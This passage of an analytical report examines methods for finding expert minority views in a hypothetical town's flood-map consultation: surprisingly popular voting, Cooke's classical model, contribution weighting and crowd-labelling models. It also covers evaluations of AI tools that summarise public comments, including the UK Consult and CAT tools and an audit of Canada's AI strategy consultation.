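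Prelec and colleagues propose discouraging this with the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring rule that Prelec published in 2004. Each participant earns one score for how closely her prediction matches the actual vote, which penalizes false predictions. She earns another for her answer, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. In the Philadelphia model, using the average predictions, "no" earns ln(33/19), or about 0.55, and "yes" earns ln(67/81), or about −0.19.

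Someone who sincerely holds an opinion has reason to think it is more common than others predict, because her own opinion is evidence they do not have. She should therefore expect to do better under this rule by answering honestly than by guessing which answer will score well.

That reasoning has limits in a public consultation. Liu writes in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* that the rule rewards truthful reports "at equilibrium", meaning that each person does best by being honest if the others are honest too. An organised campaign could break that condition. The reward must also outweigh what a participant could gain from the decision. A small payment would not deter a landowner from lying if changing the map would halve the value of their property.

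### Weights and rankings

Later researchers have used meta-predictions, which are people's predictions of others' answers, to weight each person's own answer. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, ask each person for a probability and for an estimate of the average probability that others will give. They weight each person by the absolute difference between those two numbers, divided by the sum of everyone's differences. The idea is that people who expect to differ from the crowd probably have evidence that the crowd lacks.

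Suppose ten people estimate the probability that the flood map is right about a street. Nine residents say 85% and expect others to average 80%, so each has a difference of 0.05. One hydrologist says 10% and also expects others to average 80%, a difference of 0.70. The differences add up to 1.15, and weighting each estimate by its difference gives an average of (0.70 × 10% + 0.45 × 85%) / 1.15, or about 39%. The simple average is 77.5%.

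Martinie and colleagues tested this on 500 true-or-false science statements from school worksheets, using answers from 459 online participants. They pushed the combined probabilities towards 0 or 1 to correct for excessive caution, then scored them on a scale where 100 is perfect. Their method scored 6.2 points higher than a simple average adjusted in the same way, and 3.4 points higher than an existing technique that moves the average forecast away from the average meta-prediction. Its lead over the simple average was about nine points on the hardest statements, but it had no clear advantage on the easiest, where most people knew the answer. It also showed no significant gain on an existing set of college basketball forecasts, where the forecasters did not seem to include any experts.

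The formula can give an unfounded belief as much weight as expert knowledge. One of the residents who think the town faked the map could also say 10% and expect others to say 80%, and would get the same weight as the hydrologist. The formula's model assumes that people move away from the common view only when they have private evidence, and that they move further when the evidence is stronger. Someone who moves a long way for no good reason violates that assumption, but the violation can't be detected from her two numbers.

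Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022), in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, used confidence to modify the surprisingly popular method so that, in theory, better-informed forecasters always count for more than less-informed ones. The original method does not guarantee this. The modified version outperformed the original on a set of 500 problems. People who were right more often on similar problems also had more influence on its results, which is some evidence that it was identifying expertise and not just unusual opinions.

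The method is hard to apply directly to rankings, because ten options can be put in 3,628,800 different orders and nobody can predict how many people will choose each one. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) asked for simpler predictions, such as which option others would most often put first, and then applied the method to one pair of options at a time. They tested this with 720 online participants, who ranked countries by population, films by earnings or paintings by price, four at a time. Even with these limited predictions, the method outperformed conventional voting rules. The experiment suggests that if organisers must choose between asking for a more detailed vote and a more detailed prediction, the prediction may be more useful.

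*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) extended the approach to lists of 36 options. Each of the 432 participants saw only five options at a time, and the method again recovered the true order better than standard rules did. However, the researchers used the true ranking to choose each set of five, spacing the options six places apart, which an organiser who does not know the true ranking could not do.

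### Votes by language models

Developers often ask several LLMs the same question and take the majority answer. Some researchers have tried the surprisingly popular method instead, with poor results so far.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated models' predictions of each other's answers instead of asking for them. The estimates came from how often one model gave a particular answer when another did, over many questions. They proved that if the models do better than chance and make independent errors, the surprisingly popular method with these estimates gives the right answer a smaller expected lead than majority vote does. In a simulation of four agents with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on two-answer questions, majority vote was right 85.13% of the time and the surprisingly popular method 79.94%. An "inverse" method, which used the prediction each agent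 would have implied if it had given the other answer, was right 90.48% of the time.

With two possible answers, both rules reduce to a weighted vote. Let g measure how much more often than chance a model agrees with the others, from 0 for chance to 1 for complete agreement. The surprisingly popular rule gives the model's vote a weight of 1 − g, and the inverse rule gives it 1 + g. If errors are independent, accurate models agree with each other more than inaccurate ones do, so the surprisingly popular rule gives less weight to more accurate models, while the inverse rule gives them more. But the inverse rule would reduce the relative weight of one well-informed model among several that share the same mistakes, which is the case the surprisingly popular rule was meant for.

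On real data, the original method's results depended on the task. Ai and colleagues tried 16 groups of four models. The original method beat majority vote in 15 groups when the models judged which of two AI responses was better, in four when they predicted whether women in an Indian health programme would listen to its next message, and in none when they answered multiple-choice exam questions. The inverse method beat majority vote in nearly every case.

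In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions and had each predict what percentage of language models would say yes. No method of combining the answers, including the surprisingly popular method, consistently beat a single answer. On 35 very hard questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the *opposite* of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The models predicted each other's answers better than they identified the truth, and there was rarely a minority that both knew the answer and expected the others to miss it. These were not the strongest models of late 2026, and 35 questions is a small sample, but Liu's experiment had a similar result. When four models judged 871 code-review items, the surprisingly popular rule and every version of the truth serum Liu tried were about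 one percentage point less accurate than majority vote, although they made the panel's stated confidence more realistic.

A likely reason is that models trained on similar text have similar blind spots. A human crowd may include someone who grew up in Harrisburg, but five models trained on much the same websites may include none with comparable knowledge. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) considers whether the idea could steer a single model away from popular misconceptions, and also cautions that the theory for crowds does not carry over directly.

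### Could it rescue the hydrologists?

Suppose the town asked all 5,000 commenters whether the disputed streets would flood, and only the 30 hydrologists said yes. Under the formula used for the art prices, the more the hydrologists overestimate their support, the lower everyone else's average prediction must be for "yes" to win. If the hydrologists realise how few they are and predict that 1% will say yes, the others' average must be below 0.6%. If they predict 50%, it must be below 0.3%. If they assume that any sensible person will see the error and predict 90%, it must be below 0.06%.

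Even the easiest of those targets is unrealistic. If 2% of the residents write 50% without much thought and the rest write zero, the average prediction is about 1% and the map wins. In the state-capital studies, 36% of predictions were within ten points of an even split. The method can help a minority of a quarter or a third, as it did with the art professionals, but careless answers would hide the signal from a minority of 0.6%. This problem and the forecasting results for tested experts are both reasons to put a prediction question to a smaller panel with a larger share of knowledgeable people.

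The method can also select a small minority's answer when that answer is wrong. If 0.6% of residents say that the town faked the map and people on average expected 0.3%, their answer is the surprisingly popular one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues list this among the method's failure conditions, which include cases where a wrong answer is also more common than predicted. The method would select any fringe belief that is slightly more common than people imagine. The town should therefore treat a surprising result on a lopsided vote as a reason to look at the evidence, not as a finding.

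The method is also suited only to questions of fact. If more residents than expected want to keep the riverside path, the town has learned something about public opinion, but not that the path should stay.

The largest obstacle is that the town has 5,000 free-text comments and no vote. Both the tally and the predictions require a fixed set of answers. Ai and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used yes-or-no questions because these give well-defined vote shares. An LLM could sort the comments into positions and count them, but the town would still lack the predictions that the method requires.

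The town could send a follow-up question with fixed answers, such as whether the listed streets would flood. But to write that question, someone must first notice what the thirty hydrologists said. In a consultation of this size, whether anyone notices increasingly depends on whether an AI summary includes it.

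## Weighting people by tested performance

In the forecasting studies above, crowds picked by a short quiz did better than crowds of self-described experts. An organiser can also use each person's results to weight their judgement. The log-odds rule gives the right weights when everyone's accuracy is known, but the organiser has to estimate that accuracy first. She can test people on questions whose answers she already has, or wait to see which of their forecasts come true. If she has no answers at all, she can look at how often people agree with each other, but this is the riskiest option for a minority.

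### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s, and analysts have since used it on nuclear safety, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. Experts first answer *seed questions* from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives low, middle and high estimates, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

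Her three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out how the model scores her against that standard. If there are N seed questions, and a share s_k of the true answers falls in band k when the expected share is p_k, then

T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

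Her *calibration* score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. Analysts calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Calibration alone would reward someone who always gives enormous ranges. The model therefore adds an *information* score, the average over all questions of

Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k)

where r_k is the width of band k as a share of the whole plausible range. Narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, and anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff gets zero. The output is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

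Suppose two hydrologists, Ana and Ben, each estimate ten percentages, such as the share of homes on a street that took in water during a past flood.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four bands | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| T | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Typical low, middle and high estimates | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
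| Share of the weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Ben's ranges are half as wide as Ana's, and his information score is twice hers. But six of the ten true answers fell outside his ranges, when he should have expected only one. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of ten, so each person's weight depends almost entirely on calibration.

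Most experts look more like Ben. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three quarters of 530 experts had calibration scores low enough to fail a conventional 5% significance test. But small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who gave the same ranges as someone with Ana's score of 0.83, but scored 0.39 because four of her middle estimates were exactly right and an exact hit counts as falling in the lower band.

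### Does the weighting work on new questions?

Experts are usually hired to estimate quantities that nobody can observe soon, so researchers test the model by holding back some of the seed questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 studies and scored the result on the remaining 20%, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

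"Won" here means a higher product of calibration and information, the model's own measure. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better on the held-back questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won overall because their combined ranges were much narrower. Colson and Cooke also cite some evidence based on a different measure, an analysis of 75 million held-out predictions in which the performance-weighted middle estimate was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one 74% of the time.

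Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. In one, performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and another found no significant difference across 40. These tests removed one seed question at a time, which Colson and Cooke argue is unfair to the model. They imagine two experts who put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, and the pair is then scored on how well it predicts a tail. The objection is sound, but the model's inventor co-wrote the two most favourable tests.

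Cooke and colleagues also checked whether some experts were really better or just lucky. For each study, they randomly shuffled the answers among the panel's members a thousand times. If the differences between experts were luck, the real panel's average calibration would beat the typical shuffled panel's in about half of the studies. It did so in 42 of 49. They estimate that the experts in roughly a fifth of the panels were indistinguishable, so weighting them has no benefit.

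Much of the improvement may come from asking experts for ranges rather than single estimates. Cooke and colleagues found that a plain average of the experts' middle estimates had errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted combination, and 1.46 times as large as an equally weighted combination of the full distributions. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an error ratio of only about 1.13 for the weights themselves, and this comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them.

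An expert's errors on different seed questions can also have a common cause. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 seeds asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. One worldwide surge could make every expert wrong on all eight. Calleo estimates that the 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, although the figure ranged from 8 to 15 depending on the assumptions. In simulations with strongly related seeds, a test based on the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it was meant to reject 5%.

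In the same study, all 15 experts scored below 0.001 on calibration, yet the model gave one of them 98.2% of the weight for being the least bad. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are a much better choice when no expert does well. In Calleo's simulations, too, one or two experts held nearly all the weight under the cutoff that scored best on the seed questions, and errors on new questions were between 6% lower and 1% higher than with equal weights. Weighting everyone by score, with no cutoff, reduced errors by 13% to 19%.

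Researchers have begun to apply Cooke's model to groups of LLMs. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that majority vote and equal averaging were competitive when all the LLMs were strong, but became fragile when the group included unreliable ones. Cooke's weights could identify the unreliable LLMs from their answers to the seed questions.

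### Contribution weighting

An expert who is right when everyone else is right adds little to a crowd. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore weight forecasters by how much the crowd's score would fall without them. The inputs are people's probabilities for past events and what actually happened. For each event the crowd's average forecast gets a score of

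S = 100 − 50 × Σ (o_r − m_r)²

where m_r is the average probability given to outcome r, and o_r is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 100, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no event scores 75. A person's contribution is the crowd's score with her minus its score without her, averaged over the events she forecast. People with positive contributions get weights in proportion to them, and everyone else gets zero. The output is a weighted average probability for the next event.

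For example, suppose nine people say there is a 20% chance that the river will pass its warning level this month, and a hydrologist says 80%. The average is 26%. If the river passes the level, the crowd scores 45.2, but without the hydrologist it would have scored 36.0, so her contribution is +9.2. Each of the others contributes about −1.0. If the river stays low, the crowd scores 93.2 instead of 96.0, and her contribution is −2.8. Over many such months, her total contribution is positive as long as the river passes the level more than 23% of the time, so she can improve the crowd's forecasts even if she is wrong more often than right.

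Budescu and Chen tested contribution weights with 1,233 volunteers who forecast current events on a website. The weights beat both a simple average and weights based on each person's own past score. They say this is because forecasts tend to be alike. On an easy question nearly everyone scores well, so past scores are a weak guide to who knows something unusual. They found the same advantage in 53 quarters of professional economic forecasts for the European Central Bank.

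In *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues compared the methods in a larger test, using a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The test covered people who had answered at least 20 questions, some working alone and some in teams.

| Average score out of 100 | Simple average | Past-score weights | Contribution weights |
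|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, alone, untrained | 87.98 | 90.69 | 94.08 |
| 2012–13, alone, trained | 90.61 | 92.84 | 96.64 |
| 2012–13, teams, untrained | 90.77 | 93.40 | 95.20 |
| 2012–13, teams, trained | 93.12 | 95.20 | 97.23 |
| 2013–14, alone, untrained | 89.82 | 91.83 | 93.67 |
| 2013–14, alone, trained | 90.67 | 92.38 | 93.33 |
| 2013–14, teams, no coach | 95.30 | 95.67 | 95.77 |
| 2013–14, teams, coach | 95.13 | 95.09 | 95.67 |

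In the first year, contribution weights closed 48% to 64% of the gap between the simple average and a perfect score. In the second year, they closed 28% to 38% for people working alone but only 10% or 11% for teams. A likely explanation is that team members had already shared what they knew, so weighting them differently improved the average less.

A simpler alternative is a *select crowd*, which ranks people by past performance, keeps the top few and averages their answers equally. It needs only a rough ranking and avoids relying entirely on one person, as Cooke's model often does. The average of five people with independent, unbiased errors beats the best of them alone unless the others' typical error is more than about 2.4 times hers. Chen and colleagues tested a similar method, but kept the contribution weights instead of averaging equally. After 25 practice questions, they picked the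 top 20 contributors out of 105 people. Those 20 scored 95.29 on later questions, at 57% less cost than having everyone answer every question. Fifteen people picked at random scored 93.97, even with 40 practice questions to set their weights.

### When outcomes are noisy

Forecast scores depend partly on luck. If an event has a 5% chance of happening and happens anyway, a forecaster who said 6% scores worse than one who said 30%. In a contest with many entrants, a mediocre forecaster is likely to be lucky often enough to win. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a contest with a single prize encourages people to exaggerate, because an extreme forecast can improve their chance of winning while worsening their expected score.

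One remedy is to score each forecaster against her peers' best combined forecast instead of the actual outcome. For each forecaster and question, the method finds the combination of other people's forecasts that best fits the outcomes of the other questions. It then applies that combination to the question and measures how far her forecast was from the combined one. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted people's performance on held-out questions better than the usual scores did.

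Scoring forecasters against their peers' combined forecast could be a bad way to find someone who knows what her peers do not. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 80% and a hydrologist says so, while her peers' best combined forecast is 30%. Measured against that forecast, her squared error is 0.25 and a peer who says 30% has none, whether or not it floods. She would average 0.16 if scored against actual outcomes, and the peer would average 0.41. The theory behind the method assumes that forecasters' errors are independent once the truth is given, which is false when the peers all miss the same thing.

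### Inferring reliability from agreement

Sometimes there are no outcomes or verified answers. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed estimating people's reliability and the right answers together, using only the answers people gave. *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (Kim, Lee and Chung, 2021) calls the simplest version of this method the most widely studied model of crowdsourced labelling. That version assumes that each person has one fixed accuracy for all questions and that people make errors independently.

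A basic algorithm for estimating accuracy without an answer key starts by taking the majority answer to every question as correct. It then estimates each person's accuracy from how often they matched those answers, converts the accuracies into log-odds weights, and recalculates the answers by weighted vote. It repeats these steps with the new answers until nothing changes, then outputs the final answers and an estimated accuracy for each person. This works well when people's errors are independent, because careful people then agree with each other more often than careless people do.

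Now suppose ten people say whether each of 20 streets would flood. Everyone is right about ten of the streets. Seven people get the other ten wrong because they share a misconception, perhaps that an old embankment still holds. The remaining three don't share this misconception and answer correctly.

| | Each of the seven | Each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really correct | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
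| Answers that match the majority | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Accuracy the algorithm infers | 95% | 50% |
| Weight in the next round | 3.04 | 0 |

The inferred accuracies include one extra right and one extra wrong answer per person, a common adjustment that prevents infinite weights. The weighted vote gives the same answers as before, so the algorithm stops after one round. It has rated the three experts as no better than chance and the seven as nearly perfect, when the reverse is true. If all 20 streets had involved the embankment, the three would have received negative weights, and their dissent would have counted as evidence that the seven were right.

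A better starting point would not fix this. The model assumes that people guess independently, so seven guessers agreeing on 20 streets in a row would be a much bigger coincidence than three doing so. The wrong explanation, that the three were guessing, therefore comes out 16 times as likely as the right one for each street, or about 10^24 times over all 20. The independence assumption fails here because the seven did not make seven separate mistakes.

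The assumption of fixed skill fails too, because the seven are reliable on ordinary streets but very unreliable behind the embankment. Kim and colleagues use a model in which a person's accuracy depends on the type of question. They tested it by asking online workers about athletes from four sports, since someone who knows nothing about baseball may still know football. Their method inferred the right labels more often than methods that assume fixed skill. But their model also assumes that nobody does worse than chance on any type of question, which rules out a shared misconception. The same problem arises with annotators who rate AI outputs.

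A few verified answers can reverse the result, depending on how the organiser uses them. Suppose the town surveys one ordinary street and one behind the embankment. The seven each got one right, and the three got both. If the town sets the weights from these two streets alone, with the same adjustment as before, the seven get zero and the three get 1.10 each, so the three decide every disputed street. But if the town only corrects those two answers and lets the algorithm keep its own answers for the other 18, the seven still outweigh the three. The town would then have to survey seven of the ten disputed streets to change the result. Two streets are weak evidence, since a person who guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, but even weak evidence from outside the crowd can be more useful than widespread agreement among its members.

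### Why public consultations seldom qualify

All of these methods need the same people to answer many questions. Budescu and Chen's main comparison covered people who had forecast at least ten events, and the tournament analysis required 20. But each of the town's residents sent only one comment, on whatever part of the plan they cared about. The town also can't wait for outcomes, because a flood severe enough to test the map may not come for decades.

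Seed questions would give quicker results, but good ones are hard to write. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, and Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 when there is time for a day's workshop. They want seeds to match the real questions in subject and format, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. Seeds should also require judgement and not just memory. If the town asked which homes flooded in a storm 20 years ago, it would mainly find out who had lived there at the time. A dozen such questions would also provide much less information than a dozen independent ones, because the answers all depend on the same storm.

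Cooke and colleagues recommend interviews or supervised meetings and discourage sending questionnaires to a long list of experts in the hope that enough will reply. That rules out testing 5,000 residents, but the town could test a small panel that included some of the hydrologists. The river levels gauges record over the next month would make reasonable seeds if they came from several rivers with different weather.

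For a dispute this specific, though, the best test question may be about one of the disputed streets. An independent survey of its ground levels and drainage would help show whose judgement to trust. It would also test the map itself. If the map were wrong there, the town would have good reason to recheck the other streets on the hydrologists' list before working out weights.

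## AI summaries of public comments

A survey of one disputed street would be cheap, but the town would order one only if somebody noticed the hydrologists' comments. Officials with 5,000 comments to get through may read only an AI summary and a small sample of the originals.

UK government teams have published detailed tests of two tools for analysing public comments, Consult and the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). Consult comes from the Incubator for AI, a team inside government, and the CAT comes from the Department for Transport. The process is roughly the same for both. Staff clean the comments, the software finds themes and assigns each comment to one or more of them, and officials write up the results. According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team was still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations as of September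 2026 and planned a wider roll-out in 2027. The CAT had processed about 200,000 responses by the end of 2025.

### Where thirty comments can vanish

Cleaning means removing blank, off-topic and repeated comments. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) describes a typical process, used to prepare data for an audit of a Canadian consultation. The process dropped responses of fewer than five words, kept one copy of any near-identical texts, and removed responses that had too little in common with the consultation questions. If the hydrologists had all pasted the same paragraph from a professional newsletter, the thirty comments would become one. That would lose little evidence, but it would make the point easier to overlook later. A relevance filter could also discard a comment made up of street names and water levels, even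 when the authority is legally required to consider it.

Grouping is riskier. Some clustering algorithms, which sort texts by similarity, ignore any group below a minimum size. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes one such algorithm, which the developers tried and rejected. With a minimum of 1% of the comments, or 50, the thirty hydrologists could not form a theme however similar their comments were. Algorithms without a minimum tend to put small groups inside larger ones. Mahajan's audit sorted 2,496 responses about education into nine clusters, the smallest of which had 55 members. If the town's comments were sorted into nine clusters, each would contain 556 on average. The hydrologists would make up about 5% of a cluster that size, and its label would probably describe the other comments.

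The CAT has LLMs read the comments in batches and propose themes, then merges similar proposals. Suppose each batch holds 100 comments, so the town's 5,000 fill 50 batches. About 23 batches would include a hydrologist's comment, and about 17 of those would include only one. In those 17, the LLM would have to pick out one comment in a hundred without access to the 29 others that made the same point. The CAT repeats the process several times with the comments in a different order, which gives the LLM more chances to pick out the hydrologists' point.

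A theme can also disappear after the software has found it. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the Consult software on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult produced a long list of themes and condensed it, and officials revised the shorter list before Consult assigned responses to it. When expert reviewers checked those assignments, they added the label "Other" to 14% of responses. Some of these labels were mistakes or only marked a comment as negative, but the reviewers later said that most of the "Other" themes had been on the long list.

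Consult used "Other", the label for responses that didn't fit its list, only 47 times, compared with 793 times in the reviewers' final version. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". A hydrologist's comment could be labelled "No Reason Given" because her reason wasn't on the list, and an official looking for substantive objections would then have little cause to open it.

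In a later test for the Department for Work and Pensions, the policy team chose the themes from the long list. This gives a rare point a better chance of being included, provided someone recognises its importance. Reviewers of the CAT's themes could also remove any they thought were irrelevant or too specific, so they might have removed a theme based on a list of wrongly mapped streets.

Even if the hydrologists' point reaches the written summary, it may be worded too vaguely to use. "Some respondents questioned the accuracy of the flood map" would be true, but it would apply equally to the thirty hydrologists and to the thirty residents who think the town faked the map, and an engineer couldn't tell from it what to check. Quoting some original comments would avoid this, although someone would still have to choose them.

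### What the accuracy scores measure

Both UK teams measured how well their software assigns responses to themes with an *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1. For a single response it is

F1 = 2 × (themes in both lists) / (themes in the tool's list + themes in the reviewer's list)

If the tool assigns themes A and B, and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.8. The published figures are averages over all responses.

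| Comparison | Identical lists | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and a reviewer, Scottish consultation | 60% | 0.76 |
| Consult and a reviewer, benefits consultation | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers, benefits consultation | 65% | 0.710 |
| CAT and people working separately | not given | 0.75 |
| CAT and reviewers correcting its work | not given | 0.93 |

The benefits figures come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The team found that Consult agreed with reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other, but the reviewers all started from Consult's answers and changed what they thought was wrong. Two people who edit the same draft will usually differ more from each other than either differs from the draft. If two reviewers each left Consult's answers unchanged for 73% of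 the responses, chose independently which to change, and never made the same change, they would agree completely on only 53%. The comparison would therefore tend to favour Consult even if its answers were mediocre.

The CAT's scores also suggest that the starting point matters. It scored 0.75 against people who had worked separately and 0.93 against people who had corrected its output. The two tests used different questions, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap.

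The bigger problem for the hydrologists is that an average hardly changes when a tool fails a very small group. If Consult scored zero on all thirty of their comments and 0.816 on everyone else's, its average would still be 0.811. The score also mainly reflects how well the software sorts comments into the themes it has, so it doesn't reliably show whether a theme is missing.

Other checks in the benefits evaluation focused on common themes. The team compared how Consult and the reviewers ranked themes by frequency, leaving out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, and found that the rankings differed by half a place per theme on average. In the town, that cutoff would exclude anything that fewer than 250 people mentioned. Reviewers could also mark a response "None of the above" if its point was not on the list. They did so for 4.5% of the 70,738 responses in that phase, or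 about 3,200. The team took this as reassurance that no common theme was missing, but a point as rare as the hydrologists' could easily be among those responses.

These problems do not make the tools worse than human review, the usual alternative. The CAT and Consult process every response, whereas human teams often build their list of themes from a sample of 100 or 200 and, for very large consultations, sometimes never read the rest.

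### Searching for rare points

The CAT also looks for what its developers call "golden insights", points that only a few people make but matter for policy. This is close to what the town needs. Officials ended up with 749 of these insights across 32 questions in four live exercises. The Department for Transport reports that the software had found 90% of them without help.

The remaining 10% were rare points that officials added or substantially changed, so the figure depends on how many responses they read. In an exercise about ports, with around 34 responses per question, staff read everything and found no rare points missing. In a consultation about driving tests, with about 25,600 responses per question, they also found none missing, but they read only a random sample, so a point that both the software and the sample missed would not lower the score.

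A separate test compared the CAT's themes with lists people drew up independently. The CAT found 124 of the 165 themes on those lists, or 75%, ranging from 57% to 85% on individual questions. The lists mixed common and rare themes, and the test didn't separately measure how often the CAT found the rare ones.

The department also built a calculator to help staff decide how many responses to read. Its worked example has 5,000 responses. If there are 15 themes and each appears in at least 5% of responses, the recommended sample is 120, which gives about a 95% chance of seeing every theme. A random sample of that size would miss all thirty hydrologists 48% of the time. Staff would have to read about 475 responses for a 95% chance of including at least one hydrologist, and they would still have to realise that the comment was important. Reading 475 responses would take nearly 13 hours instead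 of just over three, at the average pace CAT users reported of 160 minutes per hundred responses.

The CAT can also flag responses that stand out in a way the user specifies, which might help more. Its developers give technical expertise as one example. They didn't report how accurately the tool flags such responses, so it is unclear whether it can distinguish sound technical arguments from those that only use technical language.

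### Do summaries underrepresent minority opinions?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu et al., 2025) tested finished summaries, whereas the UK tests mostly measured sorting. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance. Five LLMs wrote 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view and then rated a summary on how well it represented that view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

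The researchers used these ratings to train a smaller model to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used this model to score summaries by 18 LLMs on a scale from 0 to 1. The LLMs' overall average scores ranged from 0.550 to 0.622, so the choice of LLM made only a modest difference. Scores improved as the number of opinions in the input rose to about 100, then levelled off.

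To study minority opinions, the team collected 1,000 new responses to each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways, by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans and by using statistics to identify the roughly 10% of responses whose content differed most from that of similar responses.

| Group | Lower representativeness, tariffs | Lower representativeness, AI |
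|---|---|---|
| People who said their view was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Statistical outliers | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Randomly chosen people | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The differences are larger than they look because the judge's scale of 0 to 1 represents raw scores from −1 to 7. The raw range is that wide because the training data also included comparisons between summaries. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about 0.64 points on the five-point scale that people used, and 0.03 is about a quarter of a point. The random groups rule out group size as the explanation. The outlier result also held on all ten original questions, with an average gap of 0.036.

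The two definitions mostly covered different people. On tariffs, only 9% of the people in either group were in both. If the team's other overlap figure is a share of all respondents, about 18 people were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance. One respondent wrote that more data was needed on tariffs and thought her view was unusual, though many others had said similar things. Another used AI to help brew kombucha, which was unusual, but didn't consider himself part of a minority. The hydrologists would probably belong to both groups, since they make an uncommon point and know it is uncommon.

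*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites this work as evidence that LLM summaries often underrepresent minority views. The work does support that claim, but its automated judge is a weakness in the evidence. People rated the summaries used to train the judge, but nobody who held a minority opinion rated the summaries in the minority tests. The judge's representativeness scores correlated at 0.47 with people's ratings on the original ten topics and only 0.20 on two new ones. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because only one person rated each case. General-purpose LLMs did worse as judges. But the judge might also give low scores for unusual or hesitant opinions whatever the summary says. The researchers could check this by giving it summaries that plainly include those opinions.

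We should expect a short summary to match unusual comments less well, because they differ from the rest. Zhu and colleagues asked the LLMs for an overall summary and did not tell them to look for rare points or claims of error. Their result is therefore better evidence of what LLMs do by default than of what they could do with different instructions.

A comment's position seems to matter less than its content. The team tested two of the models with up to 1,000 comments and found no consistent advantage for comments near the beginning or end, although the paper's introduction lists "order bias" among its findings.

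### An audit of Canada's AI consultation

Mahajan audited summaries that the Canadian government had published. For its national AI strategy, the government asked 26 questions and received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Officials processed the responses with several LLMs, with human review at various stages, and used the results to write a report. The audit covers two topics: education and skills (2,496 people), and safe AI and public trust (2,757 people). The official summary of each topic is six sentences long.

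The audit gives each person a *coverage* score, which measures how closely the summary matches what that person wrote. A model converts each response and each summary sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If e_i is the embedding of person i's response and s_j is the embedding of sentence j, then

c(i) = max_j cos(e_i, s_j)

The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings and near 0 when they are unrelated. Each person's coverage score is the cosine between their response and the best-matching sentence. If a response has cosines of 0.31, 0.45, 0.62, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.37 with the six sentences, its coverage is 0.62.

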